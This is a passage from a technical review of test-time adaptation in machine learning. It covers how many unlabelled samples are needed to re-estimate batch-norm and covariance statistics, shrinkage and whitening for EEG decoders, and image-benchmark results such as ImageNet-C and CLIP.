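Adaptive windows have the same problem. Mazzetto and Upfal assume independent samples, and cite Hanneke and Yang (2019) for drifting sequences in which samples depend on earlier ones. If the doubling algorithm were run on overlapping EEG windows without correcting $S(r)$, the noise in long averages would be four times what the threshold allows for. With $S(r)=\sigma/\sqrt r$, noise alone would then exceed the threshold in about one comparison in six, and the algorithm would often discard good data from a domain that had not changed.

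## The mathematics of how many samples an estimate needs

At the start of a session there are hardly any samples to weight, and the target estimate can be worse than the source value it replaces. Suppose that a feature has variance $\sigma^2$ in the target domain and that its mean has moved by $\Delta$. A model that keeps the source mean has a squared error of $\Delta^2$ for the whole session. The average of $n$ independent target samples has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. The two errors are equal at the break-even sample number,

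$$n=\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

The number of samples needed is 1 for a shift of one standard deviation, 16 for a quarter of a standard deviation and 100 for a tenth. Smaller shifts take more samples to correct, although they do less damage before they are corrected.

### Blending source and target statistics

A model doesn't have to choose between the two. Schneider and colleagues give the source statistics a weight that falls as target samples arrive:

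$$w=\frac{N}{N+n},\qquad \bar\mu=w\,\mu_s+(1-w)\,\hat\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=w\,\sigma_s^2+(1-w)\,\hat\sigma_t^2.$$

Here $\hat\mu_t$ and $\hat\sigma_t^2$ are the estimates from $n$ target samples. The source statistics get the same weight as $N$ target samples, where $N$ is called the pseudo-sample count. With $N=0$ the model uses only the target samples, and as $N$ grows it approaches the unadapted model.

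To find a good $N$, Schneider and colleagues work out how far the blended statistics are from the true target statistics. They measure this by the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, the squared distance is the smallest average squared distance that the grains have to travel to turn one pile into the other. For two bell-shaped distributions it is

$$W_2^2=(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2.$$

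If a feature's mean moves from 10 to 14 and its standard deviation moves from 2 to 4, the squared distance is $4^2+2^2=20$. For a whole network, Schneider and colleagues add up these squared distances over the features, which ignores correlations between features.

Their Proposition 1 assumes independent, normally distributed samples and places the expected squared distance between two bounds, $L\le\mathbb{E}[W_2^2]\le U$:

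$$L=(\sigma_t-\sqrt{v})^2+w^2(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2+(1-w)^2\,\frac{\sigma_t^2}{n},$$

$$U=L+\frac{(n-1)(1-w)^2\,\sigma_t^5}{2n^2}\left(w\,\sigma_s^2+(1-w)\,\frac{c\,\sigma_t^2}{n}\right)^{-3/2}.$$

Here $v=w\,\sigma_s^2+(1-w)\frac{n-1}{n}\,\sigma_t^2$ is the expected value of the blended variance, and $c$ is a low quantile of the chi-square distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which marks how small the sample variance is likely to be. The two bounds differ because the average of a square root is smaller than the square root of the average, by an amount that has no simple formula. $L$ leaves out this difference, and $U$ includes the largest value it can take while the sample variance stays in its likely range. $U$ is an approximation because the sample variance sometimes falls below that range. Both bounds go to zero as $n$ grows.

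The last two terms of $L$ are the exact error of the blended mean. With $\Delta=\mu_t-\mu_s$ and $\sigma=\sigma_t$ they add up to

$$\frac{N^2\Delta^2+n\sigma^2}{(N+n)^2},$$

and the derivative with respect to $N$ is $2n(N\Delta^2-\sigma^2)/(N+n)^3$. It is zero at

$$N=\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

whatever $n$ is. The best pseudo-sample count is therefore the same as the break-even sample number. Substituting it back gives an error of $\sigma^2/(N+n)$, so the source mean is worth exactly $N$ extra target samples.

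For a shift of 0.25 standard deviations, $N$ is 16. After 8 target samples with $\sigma=1$, the squared error is 0.125 for the target estimate alone, 0.0625 for the source value alone, and $1/24 \approx 0.042$ for the blend.

*Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics* (Kimura, 2025) derives a more general weight that also allows for error in the source mean. When the source mean is exact and the skewness terms are omitted, this weight reduces to the same $N/(N+n)$. The skewness terms are hard to justify, because the mean squared error of an average depends only on means and variances.

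Batch normalisation also needs the standard deviation. If this is the same in both domains, estimating it only adds noise, about half as much as estimating the mean does, and the best $N$ in the example rises from 16 to about 24. If the standard deviations differ, using the source value also adds error, so the best $N$ is smaller.

In practice nobody knows $\Delta$ in advance, but $N$ doesn't have to be exact. By the error formula, any $N$ between half and twice the best value beats both the source mean and the target average at every sample size. Larger mistakes in $N$ can greatly increase the error. For example, if the shift is a full standard deviation and $N$ is still 16, the blend's squared error after 8 samples is 0.46, nearly four times that of the target average.

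A network also has thousands of features, which shift by different amounts but usually share one $N$. The best shared $N$ is the total variance divided by the total squared shift, so the features that shifted furthest largely determine it. For two features with unit variance and shifts of 0.1 and 1, the best separate values are 100 and 1, and the best shared value is about 2. Schneider and colleagues recommend an $N$ between 8 and 128 when there are fewer than 32 target samples. By the formula for the mean, that range suits shifts from 0.35 down to 0.09 standard deviations.

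### Exponential averages that start at the source value

The source statistics can also be the starting value of an exponential average, as in the online batch-norm adaptation of Wimpff and colleagues. After $n$ samples at rate $a$, the source value has a weight of $(1-a)^n$, which falls geometrically, whereas $N/(N+n)$ falls roughly as $1/n$. The table compares the squared errors for a shift of 0.25 standard deviations, with $a=1/17$ so that the first sample gets the same weight in both schemes.

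| Target samples | Target only | Source only | Blend, $N=16$ | Exponential from source, $a=1/17$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.042 | 0.043 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.031 | 0.035 |
| 32 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.009 | 0.030 |

The two schemes perform almost equally well during the cold start. After that, the exponential average stops improving because its effective sample size is fixed, but it can follow a drifting domain.

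Wimpff and colleagues use a rate of 0.001 per window, which halves the weight of the source value after 693 windows, or between eleven and twelve trials. After the 160 test trials in their larger dataset, that weight is below 0.01 per cent. A blend that also gave the first window a weight of 0.001 would still have 9 per cent of its weight on the source.

Other schedules lie in between. *Skeleton-Guided Progressive Test-Time Adaptation for Thin Curvilinear Structures* (2026) sets a pseudo-count against $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$, so the source weight falls more slowly. Its target statistics come from the current image alone, so their noise does not shrink as more images arrive. Their growing weight is instead based on the idea that the network's other adapted parameters have had time to adjust. *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (2026), which decodes gestures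 from muscle signals, also gives the target statistics more weight as the amount of data increases. Accuracy recovered to about 69 per cent with either 7 or 14 repetitions.

### Covariance matrices

Alignment needs a whole covariance matrix. With $p$ channels, this has $p(p+1)/2$ separate entries, or 378 for 27 channels. A sample here is one reading of all the channels at one moment, not a trial. According to an identity that Chen, Wiesel and colleagues (2009) use in *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation*, the squared errors of all the entries, for $n$ independent normal samples with mean zero, add up on average to

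$$\frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2+\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{n},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the true covariance matrix and the trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal entries. For uncorrelated channels with unit variance this is $p(p+1)/n$, while the squared entries of $\Sigma$ itself add up to $p$. The relative error is therefore $\sqrt{(p+1)/n}$, and the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of channels, plus one.

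A sharper result concerns the worst direction, that is, the weighted combination of channels whose variance the estimate gets most wrong. Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, prove that for normal data the expected error in that direction is, up to constant factors,

$$\|\Sigma\|\,\max\left(\sqrt{\frac{r}{n}},\ \frac{r}{n}\right),\qquad r=\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{\|\Sigma\|}.$$

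$\|\Sigma\|$ is the largest variance in any direction, and $r$ is the effective rank, which equals $p$ when all directions have the same variance and is close to 1 when a single direction dominates. EEG channels are strongly correlated, so their effective rank can be far below the number of channels.

Whitening does not benefit from a low effective rank. In the theorem, the error is relative to the variance of the strongest direction, but whitening divides every direction, including the weak ones, by its own standard deviation. Relative to each direction's own variance, the errors are the same as if $\Sigma$ were the identity matrix, for which $r=p$.

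For the identity matrix, Vershynin (2010) gives the spread of the estimated variances in *How close is the sample covariance matrix to the actual covariance matrix?* If the channels are independent and $p$ and $n$ are both large, with ratio $\beta=p/n$, the eigenvalues of the sample covariance range from

$$(1-\sqrt\beta)^2\quad\text{to}\quad(1+\sqrt\beta)^2,$$

although all the true ones are 1. For small $\beta$ this is a relative error of about $2\sqrt\beta$ in either direction. Getting every direction right to within a fraction $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $4p/\varepsilon^2$ samples, which is 400 per channel for an accuracy of 10 per cent.

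Data with frequent extreme values may need more samples. Vershynin's error bound for such data is of order $\beta^{1/2-2/q}$, apart from a very slowly growing factor, where $q>4$ is the number of finite moments. With $q=8$ the exponent is 1/4, so halving the guaranteed error takes 16 times as many samples instead of four times as many.

### Whitening from one second of EEG

Whitening fails when there are fewer samples than channels. Suppose two electrodes each give a single reading of 1. Every entry of the sample covariance is then 1, and its eigenvalues are 2 for the sum of the channels and 0 for their difference. Whitening would have to divide the difference by zero, and the difference is what separates left-hand from right-hand imagery. In general, $n$ samples from $p$ channels leave at least $p-n$ directions with an estimated variance of zero. Adding a tiny constant to the variances makes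 the division possible, but whitening then magnifies any noise that later appears in those directions.

One second of EEG is enough to avoid this, though not by much. In their larger dataset, Wimpff and colleagues keep frequencies from 5 to 35 Hz and store 256 readings per second. These readings are not all independent, because the filter removes fast changes and so leaves neighbouring readings correlated. The number of independent values in a signal is roughly twice its bandwidth times its duration, so one second of a 30 Hz band holds about 60. With 27 channels, $\beta=0.45$, and the estimated variances range from 0.11 to 2.79 times the true ones. In the other dataset, a 22 Hz band gives 44 values for 20 channels, so $\beta$ is again about 0.45.

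Whitening with such an estimate leaves some directions with about a third of the variance they should have and others with nine times as much. More data reduce the error slowly:

| Data for 27 channels | Independent values | Variance after whitening (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 60 | 0.36 to 9.2 |
| One trial of 4.75 seconds | 285 | 0.58 to 2.1 |
| 10 trials | 2,850 | 0.83 to 1.23 |
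| 100 trials | 28,500 | 0.94 to 1.06 |

An estimate accurate to within 10 per cent in every direction takes at least 38 trials or so. In practice it takes more, because EEG power is uneven across the band and changes from trial to trial, and both reduce the number of independent values.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage makes the matrix safe to invert by blending it with a simpler one. Chen and colleagues blend the sample covariance $S$ with a multiple of the identity matrix that has the same average variance:

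$$\hat\Sigma=(1-\rho)\,S+\rho\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}S}{p}\,I.$$

*Using Riemannian geometry for SSVEP-based Brain Computer Interface* (2015) explains that this does not change the directions of the eigenvectors but moves the extreme eigenvalues towards the average. No eigenvalue can then be zero, even with a single sample.

Chen and colleagues derive the $\rho$ with the smallest mean squared error for normal data. Their formula rearranges to the familiar blend:

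$$\rho=\frac{N}{N+n},\qquad N=\frac{1-2/p+d}{1-d/p},\qquad d=\frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}.$$

Apart from the small $2/p$ term, $N$ is again a variance divided by a squared shift. The variance is the sampling error of a single sample, and the shift is the distance between the true covariance and the multiple of the identity.

With 27 channels, if one direction has half the total variance and the other 26 share the rest equally, $d$ is 3.9 and $N$ is 5.6. The best $\rho$ is then 0.36 with 10 independent values, 0.085 with 60 and 0.02 with 285. At 60 values, this shrinkage reduces the worst inflation of a weak direction from about ninefold to about fourfold. More shrinkage would suit whitening better, because this $\rho$ minimises the mean squared error, which depends mostly on the strong directions.

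The best $\rho$ depends on the unknown $\Sigma$, so software has to estimate it. The widely used Ledoit-Wolf estimate is poor when data are scarcest. With one sample, it applies no shrinkage, while Chen and colleagues' alternative uses only the multiple of the identity.

Shrinking fully to the identity has the same effect as skipping the alignment, except for an overall change of scale. The average reference matrix of the training population would probably be a better matrix to shrink towards, because it is likely to be closer to the new user's matrix and so deserves the weight of more pseudo-samples. It would require storing one extra matrix but none of the training recordings.

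Some decoders have an even greater shortage of samples because they treat every combination of channel and time point as a separate dimension. *UMM* (2023), a method for decoding EEG without labels, has fewer recorded responses than dimensions during its first trials. It uses either shrinkage or a covariance matrix with a repeating structure. The repeating structure assumes that background activity is statistically constant over a short period, which leaves fewer numbers to estimate.

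### Correlated windows and image positions

In all of these formulas, the sample count means independent samples. A trial with 61 overlapping one-second windows appears to contain 3,660 independent values, but the underlying signal has only 285. Using the larger number would understate the error by a factor of 3.6.

Shrinkage formulas have the same weakness. *Cleaning large-dimensional covariance matrices for correlated samples* (2021) simulated samples whose correlation faded over about three steps. A standard formula that ignored this correlation had an error ratio of 53 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for one that modelled it.

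The number of independent samples is even less certain for images. A batch-norm layer averages over all positions in an image, and in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the first such layer has 12,544 positions and the last has 49. If the positions were independent, a single image would be enough to improve on the source mean for any shift above 0.14 standard deviations, even in the last layer. But when Schneider and colleagues adapted ResNet-50 without mixing in source statistics, they needed about eight corrupted images to outperform the unadapted model.

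Correlation within images could explain much of this. If any two of the $m$ positions in an image have correlation $\kappa$, the average over $n$ images has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(\kappa+\frac{1-\kappa}{m}\right).$$

With $\kappa=0.3$, an image with 49 positions provides as much information as 3.2 independent values, and one with 12,544 positions provides as much as 3.3. Improving the estimate much further therefore requires more images rather than more positions. The real correlation differs between features and layers, so it has to be measured.

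### From errors in the statistics to wrong predictions

An error in a reference statistic that is harmless for one user can make the decoder useless for another. Suppose a decoder compares the variances of two aligned electrodes and classifies a trial as left-hand if the left-to-right ratio exceeds 1. If the estimated reference variance of the left electrode is 50 per cent too high, every ratio falls by a third. For a user whose ratios are 5 on left-hand trials and 0.2 on right-hand trials, they become 3.3 and 0.13, and the classifications do not change. For a user with ratios of 1.2 and 0.83, they become 0.8 and 0.56, and the decoder classifies every trial as right-hand.

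Schneider and colleagues bridge this gap by assuming that classification error rises linearly with the Wasserstein distance, as it roughly did for the image corruptions they studied. But the slope varied. When they used a line fitted to one corruption to predict the error on others of the same type, the predictions were typically off by 5 to 15 percentage points.

Kimura instead gives a theorem that bounds the adapted model's expected loss by the unadapted model's loss plus a term that shrinks to zero as target samples accumulate. The conclusion that adaptation does no harm given enough samples requires the further assumption that the target mean carries no information about the class. Without it, subtracting even the exact target mean can do harm, as it did for the classifier with a cut-off at zero. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also concludes that existing theory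 provides no universal guarantee for test-time adaptation.

Experiments also conflict with the prediction that the best $N$ stays the same as samples accumulate. Schneider and colleagues tested values of $N$ in powers of two up to 256 with ResNet-50, and the best was 16 for one image, 32 for eight and 128 for 64. With 32, 64 or 128 images, the best blend gave the source statistics two thirds of the weight, although noise in the target estimates should have mattered much less by then.

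You, Li and Zhao (2021) suggest in *Test-Time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift* that even accurate target statistics may not fit a network's weights, because the network learned those weights together with its source statistics. When the image style changed greatly between domains, they found that target statistics alone did worse than source statistics, even in batches of 200. They settled on a source weight of 0.9 for classification. For a batch of 64, that weight corresponds to $N = 576$, which the formula for the mean would justify only if the shift were about 0.04 standard deviations. Differences in class frequencies between the domains could also have made the target statistics misleading, and a larger sample would not correct that either.

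## Image experiments that vary the number of unlabelled samples

The usual estimate that batch-norm adaptation needs a few dozen unlabelled images comes from experiments published between 2016 and 2021. Researchers took a trained image classifier, re-estimated its reference statistics from increasing numbers of target images, and measured the accuracy at each sample size.

Li and colleagues ran an early study of this kind on adaptive batch normalisation. They picked target images at random in batches of 64, computed the normalisation statistics from those images alone, and tested the network on the whole target set. One network learned from Amazon product photographs and classified webcam pictures of the same kinds of office objects. Another learned from Bing search results and classified photographs from Caltech-256, a cleaner collection. With all the target images, accuracy rose from 70.3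 to 74.2 per cent on the webcam pictures and from 64.6 to 68.1 per cent on Caltech-256. A single batch of 64 was enough to beat the unadapted network, and the Caltech-256 result was very stable after 100 batches.

These were two of the better cases. For three of the six pairs of domains in the office collection, adapting to the target domain slightly lowered the accuracy. From Caltech-256 to Bing, adapting added only 0.1 points. It only makes sense to look for the number of unlabelled samples needed where the full target set improves accuracy.

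### Groups of corrupted images

Schneider and colleagues varied the sample size more finely in 2020, using a benchmark called ImageNet-C. It takes the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applies 15 corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five severities. The metric is the mean corruption error, or mCE. It compares a model's error rate $e_{c,s}$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$ with that of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

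$$\text{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}e_{c,s}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}e^{\text{AlexNet}}_{c,s}}.$$

AlexNet misclassifies 89 per cent of the images with Gaussian noise but only 56 per cent of those with altered brightness. Because each score is the model's error rate divided by AlexNet's, a model that gets half of each wrong scores 56 per cent on noise and 89 per cent on brightness. An mCE above 100 per cent means that a model does worse than AlexNet. An unadapted ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 per cent, although its plain error rate is 60.8 per cent.

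Schneider and colleagues divided the images with a given corruption and severity into groups of $n$. For each group they computed the batch-norm statistics, blended them with the source statistics, and classified the same images. With all 50,000 images and no source statistics, the mCE fell to 62.2 per cent, which corresponds to a plain error rate of 49.3 per cent. The table gives the results for smaller groups, where $N$ is the pseudo-sample count.

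| Images per group, $n$ | mCE with $N=1$ | mCE with the best $N$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8% | 71.4% |
| 2 | 98.1% | 69.6% |
| 4 | 81.1% | 67.5% |
| 8 | 71.6% | 65.0% |
| 16 | 66.8% | 63.3% |
| 32 | 64.5% | 62.2% |
| 64 | 63.3% | 61.7% |

With a well-chosen $N$, adapting to even one image helps, and adapting to 32 images works as well as adapting to all 50,000 without source statistics. With almost no source statistics, adapting to one image makes the model perform worse than AlexNet. Using 32 images gives 84 per cent of the full improvement, and using 64 gives 92 per cent.

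The middle column follows the theory closely. It exceeds the fully adapted 62.2 per cent by 18.9 points at four images, 9.4 at eight, 4.6 at 16, 2.3 at 32 and 1.1 at 64. This excess halves each time the sample doubles, as the variance $\sigma^2/n$ of an average does. It is roughly $74/n$ points, and since full adaptation gains 14.5 points, adaptation should break even at about five images. This is consistent with the results, where four images still did harm and eight helped.

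The break-even number is higher for models that lose less accuracy under the corruptions. Schneider and colleagues also adapted several ResNet-50 networks that had been made more robust, for example by training on stylised or noisy images. With eight images and $N=1$, four of these networks still did worse than without adaptation. Three of the four were also tested with 16 images, and adaptation improved all three. The break-even formula likewise predicts a higher number for smaller shifts.

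Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, ran similar experiments at the same time, but without blending in source statistics. Batches of 100 images were enough for strong results on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the benchmark with small images in ten classes. On ImageNet-C, performance levelled off at 100 to 250 images. By the $74/n$ rule, the excess at 100 images is less than one point, so the two sets of results agree.

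In both studies, the model normally took its statistics from the images it was about to classify. Nado and colleagues tested whether the benefit depends on this by storing the statistics of the first 500 images of each corruption and severity and reusing them for all later images. Performance fell only slightly. Schneider and colleagues report that an online estimate, a running average updated one image at a time, also closely matched adaptation to the full dataset.

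### Confidence as well as accuracy

Nado and colleagues also asked whether adaptation makes a model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen class, more trustworthy. They grouped predictions into bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. For example, a bin with an average confidence of 90 per cent and an accuracy of 70 per cent has a gap of 0.2.

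On corrupted images, batch statistics made ResNet-50 slightly less confident and, at a given level of confidence, more accurate. But calibration can improve even when almost all the predictions remain wrong. ImageNet-A is a set of natural photographs that its makers chose because a standard classifier gets them wrong. On these images, adaptation raised another network's accuracy only from 1.80 to 1.87 per cent, while its calibration error fell from 0.41 to 0.29 because its predictions became less confident.

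### An update rate that falls as images arrive

A running average has to learn quickly at first without staying noisy later. Mirza, Micorek and colleagues (2021), in *The Norm Must Go On*, start from the source statistics and let the update rate decay towards a floor. For the $k$-th target image, the rate is

$$r_k=0.1\times 0.94^k+0.005,\qquad \hat\mu_k=(1-r_k)\,\hat\mu_{k-1}+r_k\,\mu_k,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the mean of a feature on that image. The variance follows the same rule. To get steadier values from a single image, they make 64 randomly flipped, cropped and rotated copies of it, although eight copies work almost as well.

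The experiment was repeated 300 times on CIFAR-10-C, with the images shuffled each time. The table lists the average error rates and the weight that the formula gives to the source statistics.

| Target images | Weight on source statistics | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 49.2% |
| 5 | 63% | 36.4% |
| 25 | 25% | 28.3% |
| 100 | 12% | 27.2% |

The error falls faster than the source weight. After five images, 63 per cent of the original shift in the statistics remains, but the model already has 58 per cent of the improvement it reaches after 100. A simple explanation is that the extra errors grow with the square of the remaining shift. Since $0.63^2$ is 0.40, the first five images should bring 60 per cent of the improvement. The same calculation for 25 images gives 94 per cent, compared with a measured 95. The $74/n$ pattern in ResNet-50 also fits a squared error.

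The floor of 0.005 is essential because the rates would otherwise shrink so fast that the source statistics would keep a fifth of the weight forever. The floor lets the method keep adapting, but slowly. The source statistics lose half their weight within nine images, but once the rate has reached its floor, a later domain's statistics take 138 images to lose half of theirs. Unless something resets the rate, the method adapts away from its first domain much faster than from any later one.

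Mirza and colleagues compared their method, which used less than one per cent of the test images, with statistics from the whole test set. At the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, the error rate was 26.8 per cent with their method and 32.9 per cent with the full-set statistics. On ImageNet-C, their method did slightly worse, with an error rate of 78.2 per cent against 77.3 per cent for the full-set statistics, and the unadapted network had 86.2 per cent. The advantage on CIFAR-10-C can't be due to better estimates of the target statistics, since the method used far fewer images. It may come from the source statistics that remain in the blend or from the altered copies.

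The method also raised a street-scene detector's average precision for cars from 31 to 51 per cent in artificially rendered fog. Training with labelled foggy images raised it to 71 per cent, so the new statistics gave about half the improvement that labels did.

### Larger training sets and other architectures

These figures come from networks whose training data included little from the target domain. Schneider and colleagues also tested networks pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Adaptation lowered the mCE of a network trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7 per cent. With Instagram pre-training, the same architecture barely changed, going from 51.7 to 51.6 per cent, and a larger version got worse, going from 45.7 to 47.3 per cent.

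Nado and colleagues likewise found that adaptation harmed a network trained with 300 million extra images. They suspect that such a large collection already contains many images resembling the corrupted ones, so the stored statistics cover them. If they are right, little shift remains to correct, and re-estimating the statistics mostly adds noise.

Many current image models also have no batch-norm layers. Vision transformers generally use layer normalisation, which computes the mean and variance within each input and stores no statistics from training, so there are no source statistics to replace. The shift can still harm these models. When Schneider and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, which also works within a single image, its mCE was 72.4 per cent. That is better than the batch-norm network's 76.7 per cent without adaptation, but much worse than its 62.2 per cent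 with adaptation. They suggest that the shift is still present in the group-norm network, but somewhere harder to correct.

### Running statistics in vision-language models

Recent methods keep running statistics of a network's outputs rather than of values inside it. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, uses one network to turn an image into a feature vector $f$ and another to turn a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector of the same length. It chooses the class whose phrase vector has the highest cosine similarity with $f$, meaning the smallest angle between the two vectors. An adaptation method can collect means and covariances of the image feature vectors as images arrive, without changing either network.

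Several methods keep a cache of earlier features for each class. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a warm-up phase in which such caches hold too few samples to work well. *Bayesian Test-time Adaptation for Object Recognition and Detection with Vision-language Models* (2025) stores average features instead of individual ones and adds entries as new kinds of image appear in the stream.

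Tamang, Forouzandeh and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance-Aware Scoring*, add a whitening step. CLIP's features vary mostly in a few directions. On four variants of ImageNet, a single direction out of 512 accounts for 56 to 65 per cent of the variance, so it can dominate the cosine similarity even if it says little about the class. Their method keeps a running sum over all the images so far and uses its inverse square root:

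$$G_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}f_if_i^{\top},\qquad M=(G_t+\gamma I)^{-1/2}.$$

It multiplies both the image features and the class vectors by $M$ before comparing them. This is close to Euclidean alignment with equal weighting and some shrinkage towards the identity matrix. It also adapts the class vectors, using CLIP's predictions as provisional labels.

The shrinkage is strong. Each feature vector has length 1, so each image adds 1 to the trace of $G_t$. With their setting of $\gamma=10$, $\gamma I$ adds 5,120, as much as 5,120 images. The data outweigh $\gamma I$ after about 20 images in the dominant direction but only after thousands in most others, so the method corrects the strongest directions early and the weak ones late, if at all.

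Tamang and colleagues split each test stream into tenths and averaged the accuracy in each tenth over ten datasets of natural images, from flowers to aircraft. With CLIP's ResNet-50 version, accuracy was 61.8 per cent in the first tenth, 63.0 in the second and 65.2 on average over the remaining eight, a gain of 3.4 points over the first tenth. With the vision transformer version, the figures were 69.7, 70.9 and 71.6 per cent, a gain of 1.9 points.

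The class vectors also improve along the stream, so the covariance does not account for all of this gain. Accuracy on individual datasets is also noisy. A tenth of the texture dataset holds about 170 images, so chance alone typically moves its accuracy by almost four points. Tamang and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which they computed $M$ from the first image only and never updated it. Average accuracy over the whole stream fell by 1.5 points for ResNet-50 and 1.0 for the transformer. Updating $M$ every 100 images worked as well as updating it after each one.

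The shape of the covariance is a more plausible cause of the harm from weak shrinkage than short streams, the cause they give. When $\gamma$ was lowered from 10 to 0.01, the ResNet-50 version lost 8.5 points on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, but 1.2 points on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, even though the EuroSAT stream is longer (8,100 images against fewer than 2,500). EuroSAT's features are much more concentrated in a few directions. In simulations, too, whitening helped more as the variance became more uneven, until the weakest directions were too hard to estimate and the benefit shrank.

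Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment*, estimate a mean $\mu_k$ for every class $k$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. If the features of each class are normally distributed and all classes are equally common, the best choice is the class with the highest score

$$\mu_k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f-\tfrac12\,\mu_k^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k.$$

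The means start at vectors that CLIP computes from text descriptions. For each class, the method keeps a buffer of the 16 images that CLIP assigned to it most confidently, and re-estimates the means and covariance from these. Unlike the buffers described earlier, this one drops the least confident sample rather than the oldest, so it has no built-in way to clear out samples from an old domain.

Online accuracy was unstable when the store held only a few images per class and became stable at about eight images per class. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this requires storing up to 8,000 images, compared with a few dozen for batch-norm statistics that all classes share. Estimating the covariance without the store reduced accuracy on ImageNet-C from 25.5 to 9.6 per cent, while estimating it with the store raised accuracy from 25.5 to 28.6 per cent.

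Zhang and colleagues also ran a version with access to the whole test set, which reached 30.3 per cent on ImageNet-C. The online version achieved about two thirds of that version's gain over plain CLIP on ImageNet-C, and over 90 per cent on ImageNet and four of its natural variants. The comparison is not exact, because the two versions store different numbers of images and compute the class means differently. Some of the gain also comes from better text descriptions.

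### From corruptions to real shifts

An artificial corruption is close to an ideal case for re-normalisation because the same operation is applied to every image, while the objects, their labels and the class frequencies stay the same. Experimenters can therefore measure how much a small sample hurts performance without interference from other changes. However, the size of the benefit from re-normalisation may not carry over to a real domain.

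A change of sensor is the real shift that most resembles a corruption. Li and colleagues trained a network to mark clouds in pictures from one satellite and applied it to two others, whose pictures differed in texture, colour and range of values. New batch-norm statistics raised the overlap between the predicted and true regions from 39 to 65 per cent for one satellite and from 15 to 30 per cent for the other.

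When the content of the images changes, the benefit is smaller and requires more samples. On ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, sculptures and other artistic renditions, Schneider and colleagues lowered ResNet-50's error rate from 63.8 to 59.9 per cent, and needed more than 32 images to see any improvement. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds, the error rate fell from 78.2 to 76.0 per cent, and only with more than 64 images did it improve at all. A ResNet-50 with group normalisation had a lower error rate on ObjectNet, 70.8 per cent, without any adaptation. On ImageNet-A, the error rate stayed above 99 per cent.

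ImageNet-V2 is a new set of photographs collected in much the same way as the original ImageNet photographs. Models do worse on it, but Schneider and colleagues found no systematic shift in the statistics to correct, so adaptation can only add noise. In the experiments of Nado and colleagues, adaptation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on these photographs from 62.0 to 58.3 per cent, although it also reduced the calibration error from 0.085 to 0.065. Larger samples reduce the loss of accuracy, but Schneider and colleagues found that even with large samples, the adapted network only matched the unadapted one.

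## Brain-signal recordings replayed to compare weighting schemes and buffers

Researchers can replay a recorded EEG session, change how the decoder averages past covariance matrices, and compare the accuracies. Because EEG trials have a natural order, these comparisons can show whether recent samples should get more weight than older ones. Experiments on corrupted photographs can't show this, since the photographs have no natural order.

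### The schemes in use

Online alignment methods differ in how they weight samples and how much past data they use. In their 2025 study, Wimpff and colleagues list three earlier methods with equal weights, from Xu and colleagues (2020), Kumar and colleagues (2024), and Li, Wang and colleagues (*T-TIME*, 2024). They list Zanini and colleagues' method as using linear weights and their own 2023 method as using exponential weights. The only buffers they mention are in the 2023 method and in He and Wu's. In the 2025 experiments, they used equal weights and no buffer because Kumar and colleagues, whose decoder was their benchmark, had done so. They did not compare this choice with other schemes.

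The equations in *T-TIME* define the reference matrix as the plain average of all trials so far, including the current one, which confirms the entry for that method. The method also keeps a sliding batch of eight trials, but uses it only to update the network's weights.

Later methods vary the weighting and the buffer. *EDAPT* (Haxel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) uses exponential weights with a rate of 0.1 and no buffer. *Memory-Augmented Online Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Motor Imagery* gives equal weight to the 24 trials before the current one. *Learning aligned EEG representations with subject-specific encoders* (2026) averages the first 24 trials and uses that average as the reference for the rest of the run.

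These choices lead to very different estimates late in a session. The table gives the effective sample size and mean age, in trials, at the 200th trial.

| Reference estimate | Used by | Effective sample size | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, all trials | Xu; Kumar; Li and colleagues in *T-TIME*; Wimpff and colleagues in 2025 | 200 | 99.5 |
| Equal, latest 24 | *Memory-Augmented Online Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Motor Imagery* | 24 | 12.5 |
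| Exponential, latest 32 | Wimpff and colleagues in 2023 | 17.7 | 7.9 |
| Exponential, no buffer | Haxel and colleagues | 19 | 9 |
| Equal, first 24 only | *Learning aligned EEG representations with subject-specific encoders* | 24 | 187.5 |

### The three weightings in one decoder

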